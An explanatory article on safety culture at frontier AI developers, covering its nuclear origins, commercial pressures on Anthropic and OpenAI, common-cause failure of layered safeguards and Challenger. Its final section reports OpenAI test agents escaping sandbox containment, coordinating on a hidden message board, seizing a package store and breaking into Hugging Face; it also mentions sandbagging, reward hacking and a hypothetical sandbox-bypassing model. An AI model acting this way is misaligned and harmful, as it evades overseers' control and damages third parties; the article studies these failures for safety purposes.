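# Safety culture in AI companies and its conflict with commercial targets

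## Safety culture and the commercial measures AI companies are judged by

Safety culture is the shared attitudes and habits that determine how much attention an organisation gives to safety when it competes with other goals. The term began in nuclear power and spread to other hazardous fields, including railways and medicine. People now also apply it to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The two best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both test their models for dangerous abilities before release and watch for misuse afterwards. Both also need a great deal of revenue to pay for the computers that run their models, and the people who do the testing ultimately answer to the same executives who must bring in that revenue.

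### Where the idea came from

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine. That September, INSAG, a group of nuclear safety experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its report on the accident, INSAG-1. INSAG-1 put most of the blame on the plant's operators. New information later led the group to revise its account in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993), which put the main blame on the reactor's design. Both reports counted a poor safety culture, among managers as well as operators, as a major underlying factor.

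INSAG-1 did not define "safety culture". The group defined it five years later in INSAG-4, published as the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), as "the assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that gives "nuclear plant safety issues", "as an overriding priority", the attention "warranted by their significance". The agency still uses this definition with one small change: its *Safety Culture* web page refers to "protection and safety issues" instead of "nuclear plant safety issues".

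The last phrase requires serious treatment for serious safety concerns, but it doesn't require every concern to decide the outcome, so a company with an excellent safety culture could still ship most of its products on time. But INSAG meant "overriding" literally. It wanted each plant operator's safety policy to place safety above "the demands of production or project schedules" when the two conflict. It also asked for things that cost money: enough experienced staff to do safety work without undue haste, and an independent internal unit that scrutinises safety and reports to senior management.

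INSAG predicted that its readers would all reply, "But this is what we do already". It therefore added an appendix of questions that an organisation could ask itself, reasoning that attitudes cannot be seen directly but have observable effects.

Not everyone accepts the IAEA's wording. RSSB, the British rail safety body, notes in *What is safety culture?* that no universal definition exists, and lists alternatives ranging from "the way we do things around here" to "a safety ethic". The IAEA itself has begun to prefer the term "culture for safety".

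### Schein's three levels

Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided culture into three levels, from the easiest to see to the hardest. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safety culture in nuclear installations* (2002), a training guide for plant operators, uses his model.

The top level consists of artefacts, which are things a visitor can observe, such as documents, meetings, equipment and behaviour. At an AI developer, these include the test results it publishes with a new model, or a meeting where named managers must approve the safety evidence before release.

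Below them are espoused values, the things people say they believe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expressed one when Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, saying that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been in the company's DNA from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*. The statement may be sincere, but a listener can't tell from it alone what the company's staff do on a busy day.

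The bottom level consists of basic assumptions, which people take so much for granted that they rarely discuss them. The IAEA guide gives examples from industry, some helpful ("Accidents are avoidable") and some not ("Risks have to be taken to achieve targets"). To give two invented examples, engineers at an AI developer might assume, without anyone having decided it, that they can patch any fault users discover within a few days of launch, or that an announced launch date is fixed and testing must fit into the time left. Nobody would write these assumptions into a policy, but either one could affect a release more than the policy does.

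Trouble shows up as a mismatch between levels, for instance when managers call safety a priority but employees take risks to meet production targets. Schein (2014), in *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture*, described a consultant's method for finding out why. The consultant asks a group of workers which rules matter in their job, then whether it is ever acceptable to break them, and then why it was acceptable in one of the cases they mention. Electrical workers in New York, for example, left off their safety glasses in manholes on hot days because the glasses steamed up and they couldn't see their work. They knew the rule, and management presumably believed in it. A consultant could ask an AI company's engineers the same three questions about the tests they run before a release.

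Schein was also sceptical of the phrase "safety culture". He argued that a culture belongs to a group, whereas safety is a goal. He saw at least three subcultures in every organisation. Executives attend mostly to finances, and one told him he wanted "the world's best and cost effective safety program". Engineers want more layers of defence than the budget allows. Operators, who deal with the surprises, want good training and enough people on the shift. Schein therefore doubted that anyone could attribute one set of safety assumptions to a whole organisation, and there is no obvious reason why AI companies should be an exception. When someone claims that a developer "has a good safety culture", it is worth asking which part of the company they mean.

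### Climate, policy and technical safeguards

Safety climate is one of three things that are easy to confuse with safety culture. It is what employees report, usually in surveys, about how seriously their organisation takes safety. The IAEA guide describes climate as the atmosphere at a given moment, which people are fairly conscious of and which can shift quickly, and culture as deeper and more permanent. Climate is the usual way of measuring culture because staff can quickly answer a questionnaire about it, whereas they can't report assumptions they don't know they hold.

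Written policy is an artefact. The IAEA guide lists the foundations it would look for in a well-run plant (plans with safety objectives, recorded risk assessments, audits, training, senior safety staff with direct access to the head of the organisation) but warns that even all of them together do not amount to a safety culture. Managers often assume that changing policies and procedures will change the culture, but according to the IAEA's *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016), this rarely works while the underlying values and assumptions stay the same. The AI industry's main written policy is the safety framework, in which a developer publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers stronger protection or a halt. A release gate is a point that a model can't pass until named people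 have approved the evidence.

Technical safeguards are the tests, filters, monitors, containment measures and training methods themselves. The main ones are these:

- In a capability evaluation, staff set a model tasks such as finding exploitable flaws in software, to measure how dangerous its abilities are.
- Red-teamers play the attacker and try to trick or push the model into harmful behaviour.
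- Safety training rewards the model, while it is still learning, for refusing harmful requests and keeping within its instructions.
- Filters, often smaller AI models called classifiers, scan requests and answers and block those on forbidden subjects.
- Monitoring systems search records of what the model has done for signs of misuse or of unauthorised actions by the model.
- Containment means running a model inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment with little or no route to the internet.
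- Access limits keep the riskiest models to selected users, as Anthropic does with the original version of its Mythos model.
- Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from theft.

A company can have every item on this list and still have a weak safety culture, because people must choose what to test for and decide what a worrying result means. Anthropic conceded that it might get the first of these wrong in its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before selling them shares. NPR reported that the company said it could offer no assurance that it would correctly identify which capabilities need restricting, or that its safeguards would be adequate.

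### How the companies earn money, and the numbers that count

Frontier developers mainly sell access to their models. Individuals pay monthly subscriptions for a chatbot or a coding assistant, and businesses pay according to how much they use the model. Much of Anthropic's recent growth has come from Claude Code, a tool that writes and corrects software.

Managers, investors and journalists follow a few numbers that companies call key performance indicators, or KPIs. The revenue run rate scales revenue from a recent month or quarter up to a full year, so it is a forecast that holds only if customers stay. Weekly users are the people who open a product at least once a week, and this figure matters most for mass-market services such as ChatGPT. Benchmark rank is a model's place in public tables of test scores, and a rival can overtake it at any time. The launch date of the next model affects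 all of these. OpenAI told investors that its growth had sped up after it launched GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, according to a Reuters source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The last KPI is the share price, and Anthropic has had one that changes constantly during trading since 19 November 2026.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the American securities regulator. The public version later gave outsiders their first proper look at the accounts of a frontier developer. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to a column in the Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. Computing and infrastructure cost nearly $9 billion over the same six months. Whether the company made money depends on the measure. It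 had an operating loss of $693 million but an "adjusted" operating income of $1.6 billion, the figure in WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Under standard accounting rules it lost $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was a charge on convertible notes, which is a poor measure of the business.

Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) reported from company figures that third-quarter revenue reached about $16.96 billion, up 47% on the previous quarter, with about $5 billion of further spending on computing. That revenue exceeded the total for the first half of the year and, multiplied by four, gives an annual run rate of roughly $68 billion.

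Against this stand the commitments. Anthropic has signed contracts for chips and data-centre capacity which it can't cancel, and the Los Angeles Times put the total at roughly $500 billion, depending on how one counts. The four deals it itemised add up to about $390 billion:

| Supplier | Commitment |
|---|---|
| SpaceX.AI | $120.5 billion |
| Google | $114.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion |

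Some of these contracts run for ten years, but $500 billion is still more than seven years of revenue at the third quarter's pace, and Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the machines. Many of its customers, however, can cut their spending or stop at any time, and five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. These fixed costs and the risk of losing customers make a product delay expensive, whatever the reason for it.

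Anthropic's stock-market listing was the largest on record. The company and its founders sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, and a private sale to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia raised another $26 billion. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17. Reports of the company's value vary, mostly because they count different shares. The Paypers reported a closing value of $1.3 trillion for the shares then outstanding and $1.8 trillion "fully diluted", which includes shares that staff and others have a right to receive. WGCU's figure of $1.5 trillion at the offer price and the $2 trillion in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) are both consistent with the fully diluted count.

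These valuations can also change a lot without any news about Claude. In early October, prospective buyers considered up to $2 trillion fair. They lowered that to $1.4–1.5 trillion after a company briefing on its finances, then to $1.2–1.3 trillion after technology shares fell on 5 November. Such swings now affect employees' own wealth, as NPR estimates their combined holdings at $232 billion.

OpenAI's finances are much harder to assess. It said on 9 June that it had filed confidentially for a listing, but no public prospectus had appeared by the start of December, so outsiders rely on company statements and unnamed sources for information about its revenue. According to The Paypers, one such source told Reuters in October that OpenAI was quoting investors annualised revenue of $50 billion and projecting $70 billion by the end of the year. OpenAI declined to comment.

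The figures for OpenAI's valuation are a little more certain. The company raised $122 billion earlier in 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT owner OpenAI may delay IPO until 2027 on tech stock volatility* (2026). In September it sought up to $30 billion more at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors showed less interest than it had hoped, and by 1 December it had cut the request to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

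The reasons given for OpenAI's delay in listing have shifted too. In June it said that some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company, while its bankers, according to the New York Times, were warning about volatile technology shares. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 listing and cited safety, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). All of these reasons may be true, but an outsider cannot tell how much each one mattered. The same is true of almost any decision that a company attributes to safety but also had a commercial reason to make.

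On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary to have confidence that [its AI systems] are safe" and would not bend to business or political pressure. INSAG asked much the same of nuclear operators in 1991. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose, and its founders and an independent trust hold powers meant to protect that purpose. But Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if Anthropic makes safety decisions that hurt its profits, the share price will react and investors will have reason to press the company. His example was a choice between releasing an advanced model now and holding it for a couple of months of extra tests. What do AI companies do when such a delay would mean losing revenue, users or their lead over a rival?

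## How technical safeguards depend on people's decisions

A company will delay a model only if somebody finds a problem and the people in charge agree that it is serious enough to justify waiting. Even a single safeguard, such as a pre-release evaluation of how well a new model can break into computer systems, involves many decisions.

Safety engineers already do this kind of tracing with a method called System Theoretic Process Analysis. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapted it for AI. The analyst draws a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back to them, then asks when it would be dangerous to take each action, skip it or take it at the wrong time. Rismani and colleagues tried the method on a sepsis warning system for premature babies, an automatic insulin injector and image generators for storyboards. None of these involves a test for dangerous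 abilities, but the same questions apply easily to such tests.

### One test from start to finish

The evaluators start by choosing tasks. They could use practice targets with known flaws, which make the results easy to mark, or pay specialists to build something closer to a real company's network, from which they would learn more about what a criminal could do with the model. In a company with a weak safety culture, they reuse the tasks from last time and nobody asks what is missing. This is hard to spot afterwards, because a report of no dangerous ability looks much the same whether or not the evaluators tested for it properly.

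A manager decides how long they get. Models often fail at hard tasks until testers find the right tools and instructions for them, so a two-day test can miss an ability that three weeks would have revealed. If training overruns and the launch date stays put, testing loses the days. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers could learn from older disasters, count permanent rush among six lessons the industry has yet to learn. One of their examples is the *Scorpion*, an American nuclear submarine that sank in 1968 after the Navy had cut safety work from its overhaul to get it back to sea sooner. (Investigators never established for certain why it sank, so the case is weaker evidence than it looks.)

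Suppose a junior researcher sees a model break into a test network a week before launch and has to report it. Kroll and colleagues describe organisations with a culture of "no bad news", and mention that Meta's chief operating officer named her conference room "Only Good News". Staff who think their managers don't want bad news can reassure them without lying, by reporting that the model succeeded "in some runs" or "with substantial help".

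Executives must then compare the test result with the capability threshold in the company's safety framework. If the framework refers to attacks on well-defended systems and the model got into three targets out of ten, they can honestly disagree about whether those three were well defended. They can also change how they measure the risk, as Silicon Valley Bank did before it collapsed in 2023. When an internal stress test showed that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates, its risk department changed core assumptions in the model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

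A safety reviewer who cannot veto a release can only try to persuade. Kroll and colleagues argue that a company must agree beforehand to treat certain concerns as decisive, because otherwise the staff who raise them will have to win the argument again each time. They cite Google's reliability engineers, who give a service an "error budget", an allowance of downtime. Once the service has used it up, new features have to wait. Senior managers can overrule this, but they have to go through a written review afterwards, which discourages them from doing it often. They acknowledge that the comparison is limited, because downtime costs Google money and the rule therefore serves its long-term commercial interest. An AI developer may lose much less when its model helps someone break into a hospital's computers.

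After release, a monitoring system flags suspicious requests for people to review. A company that regards launch as the end of the job will employ too few reviewers, who may then raise the threshold for an alert to keep the number manageable. The job is difficult even with enough staff, because people who only supervise a machine tend to grow complacent and lose track of what it is doing. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing the road with a bicycle. The software had failed to recognise her, but prosecutors charged the safety driver. A reviewer who misses an alert at an AI company could easily be blamed in the same way for other people's decisions about staffing and design.

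### How several layers fail at once

Because any of these steps can go wrong, developers use several safeguards and hope that one will catch what another misses. James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, compared such layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Front-line staff open some of the holes by making mistakes or breaking rules, while designers and managers leave others that may go unnoticed for years. Serious accidents are rare in well-defended systems because the holes open, close and move, and a hazard gets through only when holes in every slice happen to line up.

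*Achieving a safe culture* (Reason, 1998) also explained what could make the holes line up more often. The layers protecting a nuclear plant or an airliner differ from one another and sit in different parts of the organisation, so only something that reaches the whole organisation can weaken them all. Reason thought this was most likely to be culture. Where staff believe that production comes first, they make more errors and ignore more rules, and managers skimp on equipment and emergency training. The worst effect, in his view, is that people leave known holes open. Shortly before Barings Bank collapsed, its London managers noticed that they couldn't account for tens of millions of pounds in the Singapore office's dealings. The treasurer later admitted that there was no excuse for neglecting this, "but there was always something else more pressing."

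Reason argued that a single cause can open holes in many slices of the Swiss cheese model together, but the popular version of the diagram leaves this out. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a paper on the metaphor's use in medicine, describes holes that open and close at random. Kroll and colleagues consider the model outdated because it treats failure as random, which is a fair criticism of the diagram but not of Reason's argument.

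Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single cause disables several safeguards. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the example of two pressure sensors that back each other up. If both take their reading through the same tap and solids plug it, or if someone calibrates both wrongly, neither will detect high pressure.

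A shared cause of failure can make layered safeguards much less reliable. If four layers each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time and fail independently, the chance that all four miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 0.01%. But if a tenth of each layer's failures come from one cause that disables all four, the chance of that shared failure is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%. Engineers call this tenth the beta factor, written β. The remaining independent failures add only about 0.09⁴, which is less than 0.007%. The total chance of a miss is therefore about 1%, a hundred times higher than if all failures were independent.

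A tenth is a fairly high value for β. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 gives 1% to 10% for sensors, according to Rausand and Lundteigen, although an older checklist from 1987 allows up to 30% for the worst designs. With the same four layers, those values produce the following results:

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance that all four layers fail |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01% |
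| 1% | about 0.11% |
| 10% | about 1% |
| 30% | about 3% |

Even at the bottom of the standard's range, the layers fail together about eleven times as often as simple multiplication suggests. But the calculation pessimistically assumes that the shared cause always disables every layer. If it disabled only two of the four and left the others to fail independently, the chance of all four failing at β = 10% would be about 0.02%, not quite twice the original figure. So the risk depends a good deal on whether a shared cause would disable all of an AI company's safeguards or only some of them.

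Deadline pressure seems able to weaken nearly all of an AI developer's safeguards at once. When a launch date is close, evaluators run shorter tests and red-teamers get fewer days. The engineers who tune the filters may stop at the first version that works, and the monitoring team may start launch week tired and understaffed. These safeguards have almost nothing in common technically, but the people responsible for them work to the same date and often for the same managers. Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause, which here would be the deadline, from the "coupling factors" that expose several safeguards to it, such as shared staff and procedures. The IEC checklist for estimating β, the fraction of failures that have a common cause, has 37 questions, one or two of which cover competence, training and safety culture, so the idea that culture affects common-cause failure isn't new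 to engineers. Rausand and Lundteigen acknowledge in their slides that the checklist's scores seem somewhat arbitrary, and outsiders have no failure records from which to estimate β for an AI developer.

At Chernobyl, a single demand for power weakened two defences. According to Kroll and colleagues, the plant's managers postponed a safety test for many hours so that nearby factories could have power to meet their end-of-quarter quotas. The delay helped put the reactor in a hazardous condition and left the test to a late shift that didn't recognise the danger.

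If shared causes dominate the risk, a fifth layer of the same kind would hardly help, because it would reduce only the independent part of the risk and leave the 1% from shared causes unchanged. Even a safeguard that failed half the time, but for unrelated reasons, would halve the total to 0.5%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this reasoning to techniques for keeping AI systems under control, and concludes that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if its failures have little to do with those of the others. Likewise, an outside tester who knows less about the model than the company's own staff might be worth having just because their pay and schedule don't depend on the launch.

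### Challenger and the gradual acceptance of risk

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the rubber O-ring meant to seal the joint had stiffened in the cold. The physicist Richard Feynman demonstrated the problem at a televised hearing.

Some engineers had worried about the shuttle's booster joints for years. O-rings had come back damaged from earlier flights, and each time the people responsible studied the damage, judged it tolerable and flew again. On the evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. After NASA's managers challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers conferred among themselves and withdrew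 it.

Kroll and colleagues draw on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Vaughan called the process behind that decision the normalisation of deviance. An organisation departs slightly from what its designers intended and nothing bad happens, so the departure becomes the new normal and people judge the next one against it. On Vaughan's account, nobody had to knowingly risk the crew's lives. The managers could follow their procedures, because by then the procedures allowed for a damaged seal.

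The same thing could happen at an AI developer. In a hypothetical case, a model occasionally tries to bypass the limits of its sandbox during testing. The first time, the team holds a long meeting, finds that no harm resulted, adds a filter and releases the model. The next model does it somewhat more often, and the team cites its earlier decision. By the fourth model, the behaviour is on a list of known issues, and when a new employee finds it alarming, her colleagues tell her that the models have always done it.

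Some organisations appoint an official critic to guard against this. Kroll and colleagues doubt that these critics help, citing experiments in which devil's advocates had little effect when the rest of the group saw their dissent as a formality. The Thiokol engineers were sincere and knew the rockets, but they still lost the argument because other people made the decision. Engineers on any large project have many worries, though, and if each of them could halt the work, little would get finished. It seems more practical to set the limits of safe operation in advance and stop anything outside them until somebody shows that it is safe. At Thiokol, the engineers instead had to show that a cold launch was dangerous.

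### Whether good organisation can prevent accidents

People who study disasters disagree about how much any of this can achieve. Charles Perrow, another sociologist, argued in 1984 that accidents are "normal" in certain systems. Their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, which he called interactive complexity, and each failure sets off the next before anyone can intervene, which he called tight coupling. Better staff can't remove either property. Extra safeguards may even make things worse, because they add parts that can interact. In 2024, for example, a badly formatted update to a computer security product crashed computers around the world and disrupted transport networks and financial markets.

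High-reliability theory grew out of research by Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and others on organisations that run dangerous technology with surprisingly few accidents, such as aircraft carriers. People in these organisations treat small irregularities as information about the whole system. They value maintenance as well as innovation, check one another's work, and investigate failures to fix the system before they think about whom to blame. Everyone is partly responsible for noticing trouble, but it is clear who makes the decisions.

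High-reliability theory implies that an AI developer can handle dangerous models if it runs drills, studies near misses carefully, and promotes people who find faults. Perrow's theory implies that the developer should build simpler and slower systems. It might give an AI agent fewer permissions, delay the agent's actions so that someone can intervene, or decide not to build some systems at all. Perrow's theory also implies that the developer should be wary of adding another filter or review committee without working out how it would affect the existing safeguards.

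Nancy Leveson, a system safety engineer, takes a position between them, and Kroll and colleagues follow her. She argues that extra controls help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking them against it. They do harm when someone adds them as an afterthought and the system then changes around them. She thinks the best option is a redesign that removes the hazard, since it reduces both the danger and the complexity. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) also draws on Leveson to criticise AI safety researchers for treating safety too much as a technical property.

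Much of the evidence for high-reliability theory comes from organisations that repeat the same operations. An aircraft carrier's crew launches and lands aircraft day after day, on ships whose design changes slowly, and soon learns when it has made a mistake. A frontier developer replaces its main product every few months, and some of the failures it fears most have never happened. Perrow's advice therefore deserves more weight for the newest models, because staff have had little time to get to know them. High-reliability methods are better suited to repetitive work, such as applying security patches and handling alerts.

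### The case for a safety culture in AI, and the difficulties

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides the dangers into malicious use, an AI race, rogue AIs and "organizational risks", meaning accidents at the developers. Staff could leak a model by mistake or fail to stop thieves from taking it. A company could neglect safety research or suppress employees' concerns. The paper recommends internal and external audits, strong information security and multiple layers of defence. A single cause could still defeat several layers at once unless someone deliberately kept them apart. An AI race can also lead to organisational accidents, for example when a company chooses a launch date with a rival in mind.

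Kroll and colleagues think that talk of an AI apocalypse distracts from harms that are already happening, but they blame many of the same organisational faults as Hendrycks and colleagues. Both papers also rely heavily on famous disasters. These cases can show how an accident happened, but they don't show how many rushed and secretive organisations avoided one.

David Manheim, a policy researcher, argues that safety culture matters because many other safety measures depend on it. Most of these measures turn into box-ticking when people don't care about safety. For example, fraudulent companies go through audits, and carmakers have cheated on emissions tests. Audits and standards help people do better when they care about safety, and shared norms then make careless companies easier to notice.

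He also gives reasons why AI companies will find such a culture hard to build. People in the field don't agree on what the risks are. Workers take more care when they see a danger constantly or when a failure could hurt them, but most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on someone else. Safety cultures elsewhere grew around routines such as checklists and exercises, and it is not obvious what routine would suit a danger nobody has yet met. People in AI also took their habits from universities, where few researchers think about harm from their own work, and from start-ups that pride themselves on moving fast. He thinks companies aren't hiring people for their interest in safety culture, and a culture is hard to change once it has formed.

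Manheim suggests starting with risk analysis, red-teaming and audits. This is slightly circular, because he also thinks audits are most useful once people already care about safety. Reason thought that direct persuasion rarely changes adults' beliefs, but that people who have to act in a certain way may come to believe in it. If he is right, a company could start with compulsory reviews and a real power to stop launches, without waiting for attitudes to improve.

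In 2023 Raymond Arnold, who writes about AI risk, examined a plan with many supporters at AI companies, which is to use existing models to help make the next, more capable ones safe, then repeat. He assumed for the sake of argument that this could work technically. But he pointed out that before each round somebody has to ask whether the next model is safe to run, and the company has to be willing to stop indefinitely if nobody can answer. Arnold expected this to go badly for mundane reasons. Caution is annoying, and employees who don't believe in the danger will look for ways around it. The warning signs may be subtle. Managers dislike having a team with nothing to do, and a researcher who disagrees with the pause can take what she knows to a competitor.

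Arnold wanted companies to put this kind of readiness among their top three priorities, and thought that staff he had talked to would place it in the top seven. He conceded that he couldn't really prove the difference mattered. His evidence was mostly his own experience of trying to change organisations, with some comparisons. A group of five hospitals in Iowa reported far fewer serious safety events after eight years of sustained management effort, though he wasn't sure he believed the figures, and hospitals have the advantage of seeing their mistakes quickly. A former laboratory worker told him that biology labs tend to argue for the lowest safety category they can get. His point about stopping is more convincing than the ranking, because the plan relies on repeated safety checks, which are of little use if a company will go ahead whatever they find.

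### Whether culture is a precondition for safety

Some safeguards work whatever the staff believe. An interlock is a device that prevents a dangerous action until some condition holds. A microwave oven, for example, won't run with its door open, even if the cook doesn't believe there is a risk. Kroll and colleagues quote a 1915 rule for machine designers that if safety requires a worker to do something, the machine should make it "mechanically necessary" to do it before going on. AI companies can build equivalents that work as well on the day before a launch as on any other day. They can test a model on computers with no outside connection, or program their servers to load a new model only after two named people have signed for it electronically.

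Some safeguards can work without a good safety culture, but someone still has to install an interlock, maintain it and resist the temptation to remove it. Reason described how crews ruined the watertight doors on British warships between the 1860s and the 1880s. With no major war to fight, the Royal Navy judged captains for promotion largely by how much their ships gleamed, so crews took the armoured doors off their hinges and filed and polished them until they shone but no longer kept water out. In the 1980s the makers of the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine, left out the hardware interlocks they had fitted to earlier models and relied on software instead. Overdoses killed or seriously injured several patients, while overconfident operators and regulators discounted the early reports.

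With interlocks, safety depends on people's attitudes in a few decisions about design and maintenance rather than every working day. An outside inspector can check many of those decisions, which makes interlocks especially valuable in a company with a poor safety culture. But they cover only part of the process. A server can check for two signatures, but the people who sign still have to judge whether three successful break-ins in ten attempts are too many.

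A good safety culture also can't supply a technique that nobody has. The developers of an American healthcare algorithm wanted to identify the patients who most needed extra care, and were explicitly concerned about racial bias. They used each patient's past healthcare costs to measure how ill the patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for the same conditions, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. The developers' concern didn't help because they didn't know they had chosen the wrong measure. AI evaluators would be in a similar position if a model could deliberately perform badly in a test and they had no reliable way to detect it. However conscientious they were, they couldn't find out how dangerous the model was. They could still tell their managers this, and in a company with a good safety culture the managers would hold the model back until someone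 could find out.

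## What went wrong inside the companies in the 2026 agent incidents

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using software tools. These agents were trying to pass a hacking test, and nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack a real company. People at OpenAI had noticed worrying behaviour three times since late May, but each time the work continued or soon resumed.

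### OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI was responsible for the test environment. It built the sandboxes, ran them on its own research computers and decided what they could connect to. The software package store came from JFrog, though OpenAI hosted it. The test also came from outside OpenAI. It was ExploitGym, in which a model has to find and exploit flaws in programs. OpenAI also switched off the filters that protect its public products, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. Anthropic does the same in its own hacking tests. This makes sense, but it means that safety depends mostly on containment.

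In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI set out what its staff saw and what they did about it:

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Did not get the significance across to the leaders who later ran the response |
| 27 June | An alert about suspicious network activity, which they traced to an ExploitGym run | Advised that the run did not have to stop |
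| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the software store | Took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement that someone had attacked it | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of internal credentials | Began stopping the tests, and made the connection to Hugging Face the next day |

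Staff investigating the June alert found that agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were leaving one another messages on a message board. Eight days later, the leaders handling the compromised software store did not know about the board or see why it mattered. They treated the compromise as a break-in, closing the holes they knew of and reporting a flaw to JFrog, but by 8 July agents were on the internet again.

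OpenAI noticed that something was wrong eight days after the attack began and nearly eight weeks after the first sighting in May. Even then, the alert was about an attack on OpenAI's own systems, which the agents had also broken into. Hugging Face's investigators had meanwhile found the name of an OpenAI server, so they might soon have traced the attack themselves.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in a blog post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that they "should have". The company also admits that its monitoring had a gap. It already used automated monitors to read models' chains of thought, the working notes a model writes as it reasons, on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted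 the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably a little generous, because the company has since used what it learned from the attack to improve its monitors.

Some of the trouble began with the test. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the test's creators have said that some may be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI could have checked them beforehand, but it couldn't simply have dropped every unsolved task, because a test of the most capable models must include problems that earlier models failed. After the attack, OpenAI also reviewed its training records and found that it had sometimes rewarded models for getting round obstacles in ways it never intended.

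### Culture, software flaws or a bad call

Part of the explanation is technical. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in JFrog's software, and OpenAI describes the attack as the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation. That could have surprised even a careful company. The decision on 27 June may also have been an ordinary mistake. Staff who test a model's hacking ability expect to see hacking, and the people on call had to work out which activity was outside the test.

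An internal team, the on-call staff and the incident responders each saw part of the problem, but nobody put the parts together in time, so one day's unlucky judgement doesn't explain the whole sequence. OpenAI's explanation is that this sort of behaviour doesn't always fit its categories of safety incident and security incident, so recognising it can take several specialist teams. OpenAI also calls cheating by models a long-standing problem for the whole field. Staff may have grown used to it, as the space shuttle's managers did to damaged O-rings, but that is only a guess.

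On the published evidence, weak organisation best explains why the tests continued, while the software flaws explain how the agents got so far. Whether the organisational weakness was cultural depends on facts OpenAI hasn't disclosed. If the on-call staff had no rule for when to stop a run, or no authority to stop it, the company lacked a procedure. If they could have stopped it but thought that interrupting an expensive run would make them unpopular, the company had a cultural problem in INSAG's sense. In its account, OpenAI neither attributes the decision to continue to a launch date or a manager's displeasure nor rules them out.

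The messages that staff exchanged on 27 June and a record of who heard about the sighting in May would help to settle this. Such evidence may still become public. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states' attorneys general have asked it to preserve internal documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The public has only OpenAI's account of why people there let the tests continue. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI for an independent inquiry. Their joint report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is about the agents. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their remit excluded OpenAI's investigation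 process, its planned fixes and the earlier incidents in training, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public. They stand by their conclusions about the agents, but disclosed that METR needs good relations with AI companies and that they had been conscious of the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in.

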